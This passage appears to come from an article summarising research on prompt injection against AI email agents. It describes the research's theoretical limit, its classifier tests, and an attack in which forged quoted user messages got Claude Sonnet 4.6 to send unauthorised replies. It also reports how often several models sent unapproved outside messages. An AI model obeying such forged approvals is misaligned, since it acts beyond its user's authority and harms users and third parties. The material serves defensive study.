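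They formalise the problem with two possible situations. In one, the approval is real and the agent should act. In the other, an attacker invented it. Suppose that everything the agent can observe, including the results of all its checks, is identical in both. The agent must then act with the same probability p in each, so

chance of carrying out the attack = p

chance of blocking the legitimate request = 1 − p

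The two error rates always add up to 1. A more capable model can't improve on this, because it has the same evidence.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that such a pair of situations always exists. Whether one exists depends on the deployment and on which claims it can verify. They argue informally that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts while each check covers only some of them, and they expect unresolvable cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

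Their experiments show that an email's wording is a poor guide to whether an assistant has authority to act. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, so that only one email in each pair claimed the assistant had permission to act. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier for injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The poor results are unsurprising because the emails contained none of the wording the classifiers detect, and whether acting was appropriate depended on the user's request, which the classifiers did not receive.

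In another test, a model revised its emails for up to 15 rounds to make an assistant send a reply that the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The assistant acted on this quotation although nobody had checked it, and mail software could have compared it with the user's sent messages. These attacks therefore don't demonstrate that the available evidence was insufficient.

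Users can also prevent some unauthorized actions by stating in advance what needs approval. In a third experiment, a colleague's email asked for a permitted internal action and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

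The purchasing manager similarly named the platform's fields as the basis for the choice. This settles whom the agent should follow, but not whether D's handling fee exists. If it does, a strict rule could make the company overpay.

The agent can sometimes avoid that question too. D's listed price is $2,400 more than A's, so a fee that only D waives matters only if it exceeds $2,400. Suppose D claims that it alone waives a $3,000 fee, and nobody can check the claim. Believing the claim would cost the company $2,400 if it is false, while ignoring it would cost $600 if it is true. On listed prices alone, the agent should therefore ignore the claim unless it is more than 80% likely to be true.
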